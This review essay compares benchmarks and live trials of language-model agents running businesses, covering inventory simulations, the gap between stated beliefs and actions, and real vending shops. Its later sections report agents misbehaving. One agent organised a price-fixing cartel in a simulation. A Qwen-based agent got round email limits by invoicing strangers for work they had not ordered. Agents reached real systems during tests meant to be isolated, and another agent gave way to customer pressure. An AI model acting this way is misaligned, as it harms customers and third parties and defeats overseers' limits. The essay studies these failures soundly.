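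The reference policy is the hardest of these to get right. Suppose a tester compares the shop agent with a planner that is told on Monday that the printing press will break. The planner orders from the second supplier straight away and does better, but partly because it had information the agent could not have had. The agent's shortfall then reflects both the information it lacked and its failure to act on the information it had.

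### Twenty-six weeks of ordering stock

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) introduces a test with all three parts. The agent orders stock for a simulated electronics importer for 26 weeks and tries to keep the total cost down. It starts with 80 units, and customers want about 20 a week. Shipping a unit by sea costs about $4 and takes three weeks. Shipping by air costs $15 a unit and takes one week, but the agent can fly in only 20 units a week. Each unit in stock or in transit costs $1 a week, and each missed sale costs $20.

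The agent can't directly see six things that affect these costs: the state of demand, the health of its cheapest supplier, the freight market, congestion at the port, product quality and the state of the Suez Canal. Each changes at random with fixed probabilities. For example, a congested port has an 85% chance of staying congested the next week, up to a limit of eight weeks. The agent sees only how long ships wait for a berth, which averages about one day when the port is clear and 16 when it is congested, with random variation. Some signals are ambiguous by design. When canal traffic collapses, the first week looks the same whether the cause is a real closure or a false alarm.

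The agent's actions never affect these hidden states. A single number, the seed, fixes every event in a run, so different agents can face exactly the same troubles. The agent must give a written reason for each weekly order. Another language model, gpt-5-mini, read these reasons and listed which of the six factors the agent had described as a current problem.

### A simple rule and a Bayesian planner

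Two reference policies set the scale for the scores. The lower one is a standard ordering rule that ignores all the warning signs. Each week it tops up the stock, counting units in transit, to

$$S = \mu L + z\sigma\sqrt{L},$$

where $\mu = 20$ is average weekly demand, $\sigma = 4$ is its usual variation, $L = 4$ is the number of weeks to cover and $z = 1.67$ sets the safety margin. This comes to about 93 units.

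The upper one is a Bayesian planner that reads the same weekly reports as the agent. For each hidden factor, it keeps a probability $b_t(x)$ for every possible state $x$ and updates it when a new signal $y_t$ arrives:

$$b_t(x) \propto Q(y_t \mid x)\sum_{x'} P(x \mid x')\, b_{t-1}(x').$$

The sum predicts this week's state from last week's probabilities, and $Q$ gives more weight to states that make the new signal likely. The planner then simulates about 200 possible futures, tries a short list of actions in each, and takes the action with the lowest average cost.

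An agent's skill score is the share of the possible saving that it achieves:

$$\text{skill} = \frac{C_{\text{rule}} - C_{\text{agent}}}{C_{\text{rule}} - C_{\text{planner}}}.$$

The rule has a skill score of 0 and the planner has a score of 1. On seed 1, the rule cost $9,101, the planner $6,932 on average and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Compared with the rule, the model saved $562 and the planner saved $2,169, so the model's score was 0.26. Scores above 1 are possible because the planner's choices are good on average but not in every run.

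Deb and Krishnan disclose that the planner has one advantage. It knows the true probabilities behind the hidden states, while the agent has only a description in words. Under the planner's probabilities, for example, port congestion lasts about five weeks on average, but the agent has to guess how long it will last.

### Similar diagnoses, different costs

Four models each played the same 50 seeds once. The researchers chose these seeds to be demanding and dropped candidates on which the rule and the planner cost nearly the same.

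| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden problems detected | 88% | 88% | 87% | 84% |
| Average delay in detecting them | 0.40 weeks | 0.42 weeks | 0.32 weeks | 0.32 weeks |
| Mean skill | 0.62 | 0.49 | −0.13 | −0.23 |
| Median skill | 0.65 | 0.45 | −0.08 | 0.15 |
| Runs cheaper than the simple rule | 42 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 21 of 50 | 28 of 50 |

All four models noticed most of the problems, usually in the week they began, but two of them did worse on average than a rule that ignored every sign of trouble. DeepSeek-V4-Pro beat the rule on more than half of the seeds, so its low mean comes from some runs with very poor results.

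Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models fail mainly in acting on their beliefs, not in forming them. The detection scores are too coarse to establish this. The grader recorded only the name of a factor, so "demand" counted as correct whether the agent thought demand was rising or falling. The score also has no penalty for false alarms, so an agent that named all six factors every week would have detected everything. Two agents can both notice that the port is congested while one expects a delay of a week and the other expects two months. That difference in belief could account for much of the difference in cost.

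### Empty shelves after a correct diagnosis

Deb and Krishnan also counted how often agents ran short of stock in weeks when they had correctly named a problem. On the 15 seeds where prolonged port congestion overlapped with a rise in demand, agents ran short in 34% to 43% of those weeks, depending on the model.

This figure may not measure how often agents knew what was wrong and failed to act, because across all seeds, every model ran short more often in the weeks when it had named a problem than in the troubled weeks when it had not.

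| Troubled weeks that ended in a shortage | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent had named a problem | 26% | 34% | 24% | 26% |
| Agent had not | 14% | 19% | 12% | 11% |

Severe problems are easier to notice and harder to withstand, so the weeks with a diagnosis were probably worse to begin with, rather than made worse by the diagnosis. A stock shortage can also result from an order placed, or not placed, several weeks before the diagnosis.

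Even a good policy will sometimes accept a shortage, because preventing every one would cost more than it saved. On the seeds with persistent congestion, Claude Sonnet 5 had both the highest shortage rate, 43%, and the highest skill, 0.70. The natural standard for comparison would be the planner's shortage rate in the same weeks, which Deb and Krishnan do not report.

Similar care is needed with their observation that GPT-5.4 underused the available protective measures. On 63% of the seeds with quality failures, it never paid $40 to inspect a delivery, although it mentioned the problem in its written reasons. But even in the worst quality state, only 6% of units are defective, and inspecting a delivery of 20 would rescue 0.84 units on average. Each rescued unit saves at most $15 in repairs and $20 in lost sales, so the $40 inspection would return at most about $29. GPT-5.4 also rarely fixed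 its freight rate, but fixing the rate is useful before a price spike, and an agent that waits until it can identify the spike would lock in the high price.

### One agent that froze and one that overreacted

In one of the two published traces, Claude Sonnet 5's run on seed 1, the port was congested from week 17 to week 24 and demand rose from week 20. The agent noticed the trouble in week 16 and skipped its sea order, intending to look again the next week "once conditions hopefully ease". Port congestion then delayed later orders. By week 22 the shelves had been empty for two weeks, but the agent counted 104 units in transit as four to five weeks of supply and ordered nothing. Weeks 21 to 24 cost between $660 and $823 each.

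In both quoted weeks the agent did what it had decided to do, although Deb and Krishnan describe its behaviour as freezing. Its errors were expecting the congestion to clear soon and treating delayed goods as available. The prompt included the rule that a congested port holds arrivals for a week, but not how long congestion lasts, so the agent had less information than the planner.

The decision in week 22 may not have been a mistake. A sea order placed then would have arrived in week 25 at the earliest, along with the trapped units, when only two weeks of sales, or about 60 units, remained. Flying in 20 units a week would have saved at most $100 a week, since a flown unit costs $15 and a missed sale costs $20. Any decision that could have prevented most of the loss came earlier.

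The quoted reasons suggest that the agent still believed it had good grounds to wait. Even if it was clinging to a plan, that would be a failure of commitment only if it had recognised that its reasons for waiting no longer held.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the opposite error on seed 25, where the canal closed for weeks 4 and 5. Within two weeks of noticing, it had fixed its freight rate for four weeks, flown in stock and ordered 80 units on top of the 117 already in transit. Those 197 units would last almost ten weeks and were more than twice the level at which the simple rule stops ordering. In week 6 the agent correctly reported that the canal was reopening, but it could not cancel what it had bought. Its skill on this seed was −1.45.

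This agent did not abandon a decision either. It judged that the closure called for a large response and carried one out. But in week 4 it described the disruption as "confirmed", when the ship counts were not yet enough to tell a real closure from a false alarm. In the simulation, a collapse in traffic means a real closure about 71% of the time. The agent turned out to be right, but it was more certain than the evidence allowed, and it could not yet know whether the closure would be short or long. Some of the later cost was bad luck, because customs held up deliveries at the port in weeks 6 and 7.

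Both agents therefore seem to have misjudged how large a response was needed. Claude Sonnet 5's wider results show a similar pattern. On all nine seeds where it did worse than the rule, it spent more on air freight than the amount by which it lost. About nine in ten of its air orders on those seeds responded to a real disruption, so it was overpaying to deal with real problems.

### Why a knowing-doing gap is not yet weak commitment

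Deb and Krishnan find a gap between the correct beliefs an agent states and the actions it then takes, which they call a *knowing-doing gap*. They divide an agent's work into estimating the state of the world and controlling it. Judgement includes choosing how to respond, so an agent that sees congestion but orders the wrong amount has made an error of judgement.

To demonstrate weak commitment, an experiment would have to show that an agent decided on a response, still had good reason for it, and didn't carry it out. STOCKTAKE records what the agent believed but does not separately record what it had decided. The agent also submits its reason and its order together, which leaves no time for a decision to be forgotten or displaced.

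A small gap between judgement and commitment does not guarantee good decisions. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested models on cancer treatment and found that some named the right option and then asked for more information instead of recommending it. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a gap of only 3.1%, because it committed more readily to some option, often a wrong one. Asking for more information can be good judgement when the wrong treatment would do more harm than another consultation.

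### A correct calculation and the wrong button

Others had already noticed that models could describe a good strategy without following it, but *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) was the first to measure this problem. It used a *bandit* task, in which a player has 50 turns to press buttons that pay out different random amounts. The player must divide its turns between the best button so far and buttons it knows little about.

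A standard method called UCB, for "upper confidence bound", gives each button a value such as

$$\bar r_a + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n_a}},$$

where $\bar r_a$ is the button's average payout so far, $n_a$ is the number of times the player has pressed it, $t$ is the turn and $c$ sets the weight on exploring. The player presses the button with the highest value. The second term is large for buttons with few presses, so the method tries every button before it settles.

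Schmied and colleagues told Gemma2 27B, a model from 2024, to write out this method, calculate the values and act on them. It correctly identified the button with the highest value in 87% of cases. But even when its calculation was correct, it pressed that button only 21% of the time. It pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time, though the paper's introduction gives this figure as 64%.

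This is closer to a failure of commitment than anything in STOCKTAKE, because the model had an explicit rule, worked out what the rule required and then did something else. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, similarly describes models stating a correct algorithm and failing to carry it out. That failure could equally be an execution error.

Alternatively, the model may never have adopted the rule. Its instructions were to maximise its reward, and pressing a button that had already given high rewards would seem a good way to do that. When the researchers made the model try every button at the start, it almost matched UCB. It could evidently choose well among options it knew, but struggled to give up a known reward to learn about an unknown one. Training smaller Gemma2 models on the rewards they earned also made them explore more, though still too little.

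### Looking for beliefs inside the network

Besides reading a model's written reasons, researchers can measure what it believes with a *probe*, a simple statistical classifier trained to read some fact from the model's hidden states. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) used probes to study how four small models decide whether to use a calculator or a search engine.

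Each model first answered every question ten times without tools. If it got any attempt wrong, the question counted as needing a tool. The model then had the tool available, and its choice of whether to use it was compared with this standard. The choices were wrong for 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual questions.

One probe predicted whether the model needed the tool, and another predicted whether the model would use it. In the layers just before the model wrote its first word, the two probes relied on nearly unrelated features of the hidden state. The researchers traced individual questions for two of the models and found that most wrong choices occurred on questions where the first probe correctly predicted whether the tool was needed. When an outside program forced the models to follow that probe, wrong choices fell from 42% to 9% for Qwen3-8B on arithmetic,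 and by a third to three-fifths in the other three tests.

These results show that the hidden states contain useful information, but not that the model treats it as a belief. For example, a probe could predict trouble with arithmetic from the length of the numbers. Changing the hidden state along the second probe's direction changed the model's choice, but Cheng and colleagues had no comparable test for the first probe and describe the evidence for it as correlational. Some of the "wrong" choices were also harmless. On arithmetic, nine in ten of Qwen3-8B's wrong choices were to use a calculator when it would have got the answer right without one.

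Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, applied a similar method to games. In the simplest one, two players repeatedly choose A or B, and a table gives the payoff for each combination. The opponent chooses at random with fixed probabilities, which the model has to infer from past rounds. The researchers used a probe to read the model's estimate $b$ of these probabilities, then worked out the best reply to it:

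$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{a'} b(a')\,u(a, a'),$$

where $u(a,a')$ is the payoff when the model plays $a$ and the opponent plays $a'$.

Playing $a^*$ would have earned more than the model's own choices in about 95% of games. Llama 3.1 70B achieved 34% of the possible improvement over random play, and best replies to its decoded estimate would have achieved nearly all the rest. The pattern was the same when the researchers asked the models to state their estimates in words and calculated the best replies to those.

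As in STOCKTAKE, the reference policy has no better information than the model, but the choice here is much simpler. Failing to use a belief about the opponent cannot explain all of the model's loss, because the payoffs were random and in half of all games one option is better whatever the opponent does. In the researchers' sample game, A yields 4.2 or 4.4 and B yields 9.6 or 7.9. A model that chooses A there has misread or ignored the table, regardless of what it believes about its opponent.

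Part of the problem was that the models preferred the letter A. They often gave the best choice a probability above 90% when it was A, but much less when it was B. They also had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning, so the experiment tested snap decisions. In a later test with GPT-5.4 mini, the gap largely closed with two options but returned with three.

### Stated reasons and actual beliefs

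STOCKTAKE relies on the reasons agents give, which may not be what produced their actions. If an agent knew of a problem but didn't mention it, its detection score would be too low.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied when a model settles on a choice. They had gpt-oss-20b navigate a small grid with a key and a locked door, interrupted its written reasoning at many points and asked for a move each time. The preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. Where the text contained an explicit decision, the preference had nearly always settled first, typically 523 tokens earlier. Much of the reasoning therefore came after the choice. A reader cannot assume that this later reasoning shaped the decision, although the reasons it gives may still be true.

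The two ways of measuring belief can lead to opposite diagnoses. Before the models answered each question, Cheng and colleagues also had them state whether they needed a tool. The models mostly acted in line with these statements, but the statements were a poor guide to whether they needed the tool. Llama-3.1-8B answered "no" for every factual question and never searched. Going by its statements, the model judged badly but acted consistently, whereas according to the probe it judged its need for the tool mostly correctly but failed to act on that judgement. Asking also changed what the models did on 18% to 49% of the problems, so it didn't simply reveal a belief that was already guiding their actions.

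### The case for judgement

Errors of judgement best explain the STOCKTAKE traces. Both agents acted as their reasons implied, but both were wrong about how long a disruption would last or how much stock it required. The averages also fit this explanation, because the models differed much more in the cost of their responses than in whether they noticed the problems. If this is right, an agent would gain more from a better method for sizing orders than from reminders to follow through.

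The matrix games give a reason to doubt this. The model had a payoff table and a good estimate of its opponent, sometimes stated in its own words, and only had to compare two numbers. It is hard to see what it failed to understand. The claim also becomes impossible to refute if every poor action counts as evidence of poor judgement, because no experiment could then find a failure of commitment.

### The case for commitment

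The bandit experiment, in which the model worked out the right button and pressed another, is still the best evidence for weak commitment in a single decision. The Civilization VI agents, which left many of their diary plans undone, are more relevant to longer tasks because they had time to drop a decision.

These results are inconclusive. The model in the bandit experiment was small and old, and it may never have accepted the rule. Andrews and colleagues could not tell neglected plans from plans the agents had good reason to drop. In Arjmandi's experiment with a commitment store, the agent never saw the plan it supposedly abandoned. When Sinha and colleagues supplied the plan and asked models only to keep a running total, the models still made mistakes, but those were execution errors.

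STOCKTAKE could be adapted to test commitment properly. Each agent would write down its orders for the next four weeks and the events that would make it change them. The Bayesian planner could check each week whether that plan was still worth following. If an agent dropped a sound plan when none of the listed events had occurred, it would have failed to keep a commitment. Comparing the agent with a second copy of the model, given the same record without the plan, would show whether having made the decision had any effect.

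### The case that the division is too coarse

The preference for the letter A is hard to classify as a failure of either judgement or commitment. Something unrelated to the task has influenced the model's output, but the model has neither misread the game nor given up a decision.

Okcu and colleagues instead divide decisions into three parts: what the agent believes about its situation, which outcomes it prefers, and how it turns these into an action. They estimated the loss from actions that did not fit the agent's own beliefs and preferences. Reasoning before acting reduced this loss from 0.467 to 0.268 on their scale, even though the probes recovered a less precise estimate of the agent's position afterwards. So an agent can act more consistently with its beliefs and preferences without having a more precise picture of its situation, and a single score for judgement would not show the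 difference.

But a finer division needs more measurements, and each adds uncertainty. Okcu and colleagues inferred the agent's preferences from its moves, and their best estimate of those preferences predicted only 45% of new moves, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. Some of the loss they attribute to inconsistency may therefore come from errors in the inferred preferences. The evidence also comes from only one model on one grid.

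The coarser division can still help developers decide what to fix. If the agents in STOCKTAKE already notice most problems, better detection alone will save little money, and developers should work on how agents respond. But the two categories don't show whether a bad response was a poor choice, a slip or an abandoned decision. To find out, a tester needs to know what the agent had chosen to do before it acted.

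## What changes when agents leave the simulation

In the inventory simulation STOCKTAKE, an agent could order too much stock, but customers could not persuade it to give discounts. A program generated every delay and price rise, and the researchers could start another run after a bad one.

Designers can make a simulation more realistic by delaying results and making signals ambiguous, but they still decide how long a delay can last and what each signal can mean. When sales fall in a real shop, the cause may be the price, the weather or a new rival, and the owner may never learn which. People are harder to imitate, because a real customer who wants a lower price will try a second argument when the first one fails. Mistakes also do more harm outside a simulation, because nobody can restore the money or bring back a customer who has left for good. A live agent can also meet situations that no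 designer would have thought to include.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents had reached real systems during tests that were supposed to be isolated.

### Scoring decisions from a saved log

A saved log is even further from live work than a simulation is, because nothing in it responds to the agent. For example, a log might show the shop agent spending Friday morning waiting for the broken printing press. A tester shows a different agent this log up to Thursday evening, and it chooses to order 100 notebooks from the second supplier. If the tester then skips to Friday afternoon in the same log, the agent sees no order and no delivery on the way. It may order the notebooks again or appear to have ignored its own decision. In both cases, the tester is judging the agent on a history that it would not have produced.

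*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured how quickly the log of an old run stops matching what happens after a switch to another model. Such switches occur in model routing, where a program saves money by sending each step of a task to the cheapest model that can handle it. Developers often test these programs by looking up what each model did in old runs. Gonuguntla instead switched models partway through software repair tasks and let the new model continue in a working copy of the environment. In control runs, the original model continued from the same point, because two runs of the same model can also differ. The table shows how much of the remaining log stayed valid, meaning the share of its actions that the new run reproduced before first departing from it.

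| Point of the switch | Original model continues | Other model takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller to larger model, 30% of the way through | 27% | 3% |
| Smaller to larger model, 70% of the way through | 63% | 34% |
| Larger to smaller model, 30% of the way through | 74% | 8% |
| Larger to smaller model, 70% of the way through | 86% | 39% |

After an early switch, about three-quarters of the runs diverged from the logged actions at their first action. The last two rows give the clearest evidence, because the larger model mostly repeated its actions when nothing had changed. The smaller model often didn't, so its log didn't reliably predict its next run.

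The measure is strict because commands had to match the log character for character. A run that lists the files in a slightly different format counts as departing from the log, even though the files are in the same state. Many of the "invalid" states may therefore have been close to the real ones.

Outcomes would be better evidence, but there are very few. Both models were small Qwen models and solved between 0% and 3% of the tasks. A log-based prediction missed all three successes that followed a switch and predicted two successes that did not happen. Always predicting failure would have been right in two of those five cases.

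Statisticians can try to correct for the mismatch by giving more weight to logged runs that the new agent would have been likely to produce. If agent $A$ wrote the log and agent $B$ is the one under test, a run of $T$ actions gets the weight

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_B(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_A(a_t \mid h_t)}.$$

This product compounds like $p^t$. If $B$ is 20% less likely than $A$ to take each logged action, the weight after 50 actions is $0.8^{50}$, or about one in 70,000. Nearly all runs then have negligible weight, and the estimate depends on a few unusual ones. Gonuguntla expects this problem to be severe for agents because their actions are free text and the models disagree so early.

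A log can therefore test a single choice, but not whether the agent would keep to it.

### A simulated vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents, runs simulated and live businesses. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent operates a simulated vending machine for a year. The agent starts with $500, orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, and its score is the money in its account at the end. According to Epoch AI's results page, also titled *Vending-Bench 2*, the second version added dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds.

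GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of $15,515 over five runs. Claude Opus 5 follows with $11,182, Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937 and GPT-5.6 Sol with $9,619. Earlier in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about $8,000, well ahead of its rivals at the time. Even GPT-6 Astra earns only about a quarter of the $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could make, and that estimate doesn't come from a person playing.

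A higher simulated balance does not always mean better management, because the balance doesn't show how an agent made its money. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes a version of the simulation in which several agents run competing machines at one location. Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing agreement and steered its competitors towards expensive suppliers. In a live market, the agreement could have led to prosecution.

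Some of the failures resemble those in earlier experiments. In one run, GPT-5.1 paid a supplier before receiving the order details, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business. Like the shop agent that counted a promised delivery as stock, GPT-5.1 acted on an assumption it could have checked.

### A fixed rule against sixteen models

*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) is a harder simulation. An agent runs a software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It has 34 tools for setting prices, buying advertisements, funding research and negotiating with large clients. It cannot see how satisfied customers are or how much they would pay, and research spending may take weeks to show any effect. The run ends in bankruptcy if the company's cash falls below zero.

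The harness clears the agent's record at the start of each simulated week, keeping only the instructions and a memory file. A decision therefore lasts beyond the week only if the agent wrote it down or can work it out from the company's data. Sixteen models each ran the company three times.

| | Final cash in the best run | Bankruptcies |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | $15.8 million | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
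| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.37 million | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $0.07 million | 1 of 3 |

Of the other eleven models, seven finished their best run with less than $100,000 and four went bankrupt every time. These figures show only the best of three attempts, so they overstate how well the less consistent models usually do. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, went bankrupt in two of its three runs, and its average is about $3.8 million if those count as zero.

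The rule at the top of the table uses no language model. It keeps prices and usage limits fixed, concentrates advertising and development on a few customer groups, and adjusts only the company's computing capacity. This seems to favor commitment, since the strategy that changed least beat every agent that could revise its strategy.

But Chen and colleagues found the rule's settings by trying many combinations in the simulator and keeping the best. Each agent had to learn about the market while running the company, with no practice runs. Like the planner that knew on Monday that the press would break, the rule had the benefit of information the agents lacked. Its result shows that a nearly fixed plan can succeed in this simulation even though customers and competitors keep changing, but not whether the agents failed to find such a plan or found one and didn't keep it.

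*CEO Arena* (2026) gave its rule less of an advantage. Eight models competed against a fixed rule in the same markets, and the rule's settings came from a separate search across 75 simulated worlds. The rule never went bankrupt but came fourth of nine. The simulation was also different, so the top three models may have done better for other reasons.

The amount of revision does not explain the ranking in CEO-Bench either. In their best runs, Claude Fable 5 kept adjusting its plan to the end, Claude Opus 4.8 became passive once it had built up cash, and Claude Opus 4.7 soon settled into cutting costs. Among these three, the models that revised more also earned more, but the rule earned more than any of them with the least revision.

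There is some evidence that judgement mattered. Every week the agents forecast their cash four weeks ahead, and in the first month Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were much more accurate than three of the weakest models. However, two of the best models will differ from three of the worst in many ways, and not all of those differences will be causes of success.

### A discount code in a real shop

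In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, an experiment called Project Vend. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers on Slack. The customers were real, but parts of the business were staged. Andon Labs's staff filled the shelves, and the company acted as the wholesaler without telling the agent.

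Customers soon persuaded Claudius to give them discount codes. A single code costs a shop very little, but Claudius then let many other people use those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted them. It also gave some goods away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. One concession on price became grounds for others. Anthropic describes this as a general pattern and does not trace any one code from start to finish.

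An employee asked why Claudius gave Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up "99%" of its customers. The discount lowered the price for almost everyone. If the shop bought an item for $2 and priced it at $2.50, the discount would turn a profit of 50 cents into a loss of about 12 cents. Claudius praised the objection and, after more discussion, announced that it would abolish the discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

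This is one of the clearest cases of an agent dropping a sound decision. The agent heard a good reason, announced a plan based on it, and then went back to its old behaviour while the reason still held. But it may have announced the plan only because it gives way too easily, agreeing first with the employee who objected to discounts and then with the next customer who asked for one, without forming a view of its own. It could also have lost track of the plan, because the shop's full history did not fit in its context window and it had to rely on notes.

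Some of Claudius's failures came from poor judgement rather than generosity. The steepest fall in the shop's value came from metal cubes, which Claudius priced below cost because it hadn't checked their cost before quoting prices. It also passed up an easy profit when a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that sell online for $15. Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind.

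### Procedures, tools and a supervisor

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent received software for tracking customers and orders, a stock list that always showed what each item had cost, and a web browser for comparing suppliers. It could also collect payment before placing an order. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared as the phase went on.

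One of the most effective changes was requiring the agent to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before it replied to a request for a new product. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both were more realistic. Because the check came first, a sensible price depended less on how the agent responded to pressure in conversation.

The new supervisor was less successful. Anthropic added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to set Claudius's sales targets and approve or reject financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Seymour Cash approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits.

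A refund costs the shop more than a discount on the same item. Suppose discounts averaged 25%, refunded and discounted items had the same average price, and the shop gave $D$ discounts and $R$ refunds in a typical month before the supervisor arrived. In units of that average price, cutting discounts by 80% saves $0.8 \times 0.25 \times D = 0.2D$, while tripling refunds costs an extra $2R$. The extra refunds would exceed the saving if the shop had been giving more than one refund for every ten discounts. Anthropic does not publish the counts, but it suspects that the shop became profitable despite the supervisor.

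Anthropic points out that both agents ran on the same model and shared many of the same blind spots. They therefore could not be relied on to catch each other's errors, and the same is true of copies of an agent that vote after reading the same mistaken summary.

No one can say how much each change contributed, because Anthropic introduced new models, tools and instructions over the same period, with no clear division between the phases. Customers' behavior also changed, because employees had grown tired of pressing for discounts.

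In another trick, an employee proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to go ahead until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Seymour Cash then cancelled the plan. It responded well to the correction, but it received one only because someone in the conversation happened to know the law. A simulated customer would probably never have raised the subject.

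Anthropic then let journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* test the system in their newsroom to see how it coped with people it did not control. Futurism reports that the agents there ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and that these purchases ruined the business.

### Live businesses in 2026

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counted seven live vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that after a year he did not think people could do much better than the agent at Anthropic's office. He helped build the system, and no human manager ran the same machine for comparison.

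The company's first street shop has had a harder start. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders signed a three-year lease in San Francisco at $7,500 a month and gave $100,000 to Luna, an agent built on a Claude model. After about four months the shop was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Four months' rent is $30,000, so nearly half of the loss may come from a lease the founders chose.

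Like Claudius, Luna made small concessions. It approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop with no staff and forced it to close for the day. Employees arrived late 27 times, and each time Luna told them not to worry. One employee said that Luna forgets things and needs its staff to manage it.

At the end of 2026, Andon Labs ran a larger test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which agents thought up and ran 15 real businesses. All 15 lost money. Faisal's news report, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026), adds that three models ran five businesses each, with $1,000 per business. The agents had bank accounts, payment systems and a browser, but were not allowed to contact strangers to sell to them.

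| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales across five businesses | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| Average loss per business | $89 | $203 | $256 |
| Smallest and largest loss | $18 and $254 | $95 and $503 | $130 and $311 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything. It spent little on advertising and turned away customers because it took a rule about delivery within 24 hours too literally. An agent that spent nothing would have beaten all three agents. If GPT-6.2 Astra expected advertising to lose money within 77 hours, holding back was good judgement under this scoring, but we can't tell from the score whether it made that judgement or was unable to run a business.

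Claude Fable 5.2 sold the most but also lost more money. It brought in $698, and its losses imply that it spent about $1,710, or roughly $155 per sale, while the average sale was worth about $63. Faisal reports that 1.7% of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At a 4% rate, its revenue would have been about $1,640, still slightly short of breaking even.

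Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) is a self-published trial with one run per model, so it is best read as an anecdote. Seven agents each had $300 and 72 hours to make money, and none earned anything from a customer. When one of them, based on Qwen 3.8, reached its outgoing email limits, it began sending strangers invoices for work they had not ordered, because the payment company would deliver those. It tried to get around the limit instead of reconsidering its plan. The organisers stopped the run and cancelled the invoices.

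### Whether simulated scores predict live results

To show directly what changes outside the simulation, a test would need to have the same agent run the same kind of business in both settings, and none of these tests did that. They also differ in length, number of attempts and baseline.

| | Length | Attempts | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | One simulated year | Five runs per model | Estimate for a strong human strategy |
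| CEO-Bench | 500 simulated days | Three runs per model | Fixed rule tuned in the simulator |
| Project Vend | Months | One business, later in several places | None |
| Andon Market (Luna's shop) | Four months so far | One shop | None |
| Make Me a Million-Bench | 77 hours | Five businesses per model | None |

Some evidence suggests that simulated and live results at least move in the same direction. Newer models earn more in Vending-Bench 2, and Project Vend improved after Anthropic switched to newer models. But the live shop also gained better tools and stricter procedures at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the models.

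The rankings are even weaker evidence that results in simulation carry over to live businesses. GPT-6 Astra beats Claude Opus 5 in Vending-Bench 2, and a later version of GPT-6 Astra lost less money than a later Claude model in the 15 live businesses. With only two developers, the orders would match half the time by chance. The gap between the models' average live losses is also only about 1.3 times its standard error, so it could easily disappear if each model ran another five businesses. The winner of the live test also came first by spending little, while an agent in the simulation has to make sales to earn $15,515.

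The two simulations give different results for the same models. In Vending-Bench 2, Claude Opus 4.7 finishes slightly ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. In CEO-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol's best run ended with about 160 times as much money as Claude Opus 4.7, but GPT-5.6 Sol also went bankrupt more often, so a cautious owner might prefer Claude Opus 4.7. If results in one simulated business don't reliably predict results in another, we need further evidence before trusting either simulation to predict results in a real business.

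Results also depend on the harness. When Chen and colleagues replaced their own simple harness with commercial ones, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took fewer actions per simulated day and ended with less money. A company that gives the same model different tools should therefore not expect it to match the published score.

The live losses do not prove the simulations wrong. New businesses often spend money before they earn any. When Chen and colleagues shortened CEO-Bench to 50 days, every model they tested finished below its starting balance, and Make Me a Million-Bench lasted only 77 hours. A model that lost money in that time could still go on to run a profitable company, and strong early sales would not rule out failure within a year.

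The real world is sometimes easier for an agent than a simulation, so a simulated score is not necessarily an upper limit on live performance. Live agents can get help from people, as Claudius did when a colleague knew about the onion law. Andon Labs' staff will also order and restock goods for its vending machines on request. Simulations can add difficulties of their own, such as clearing the agent's record every week.

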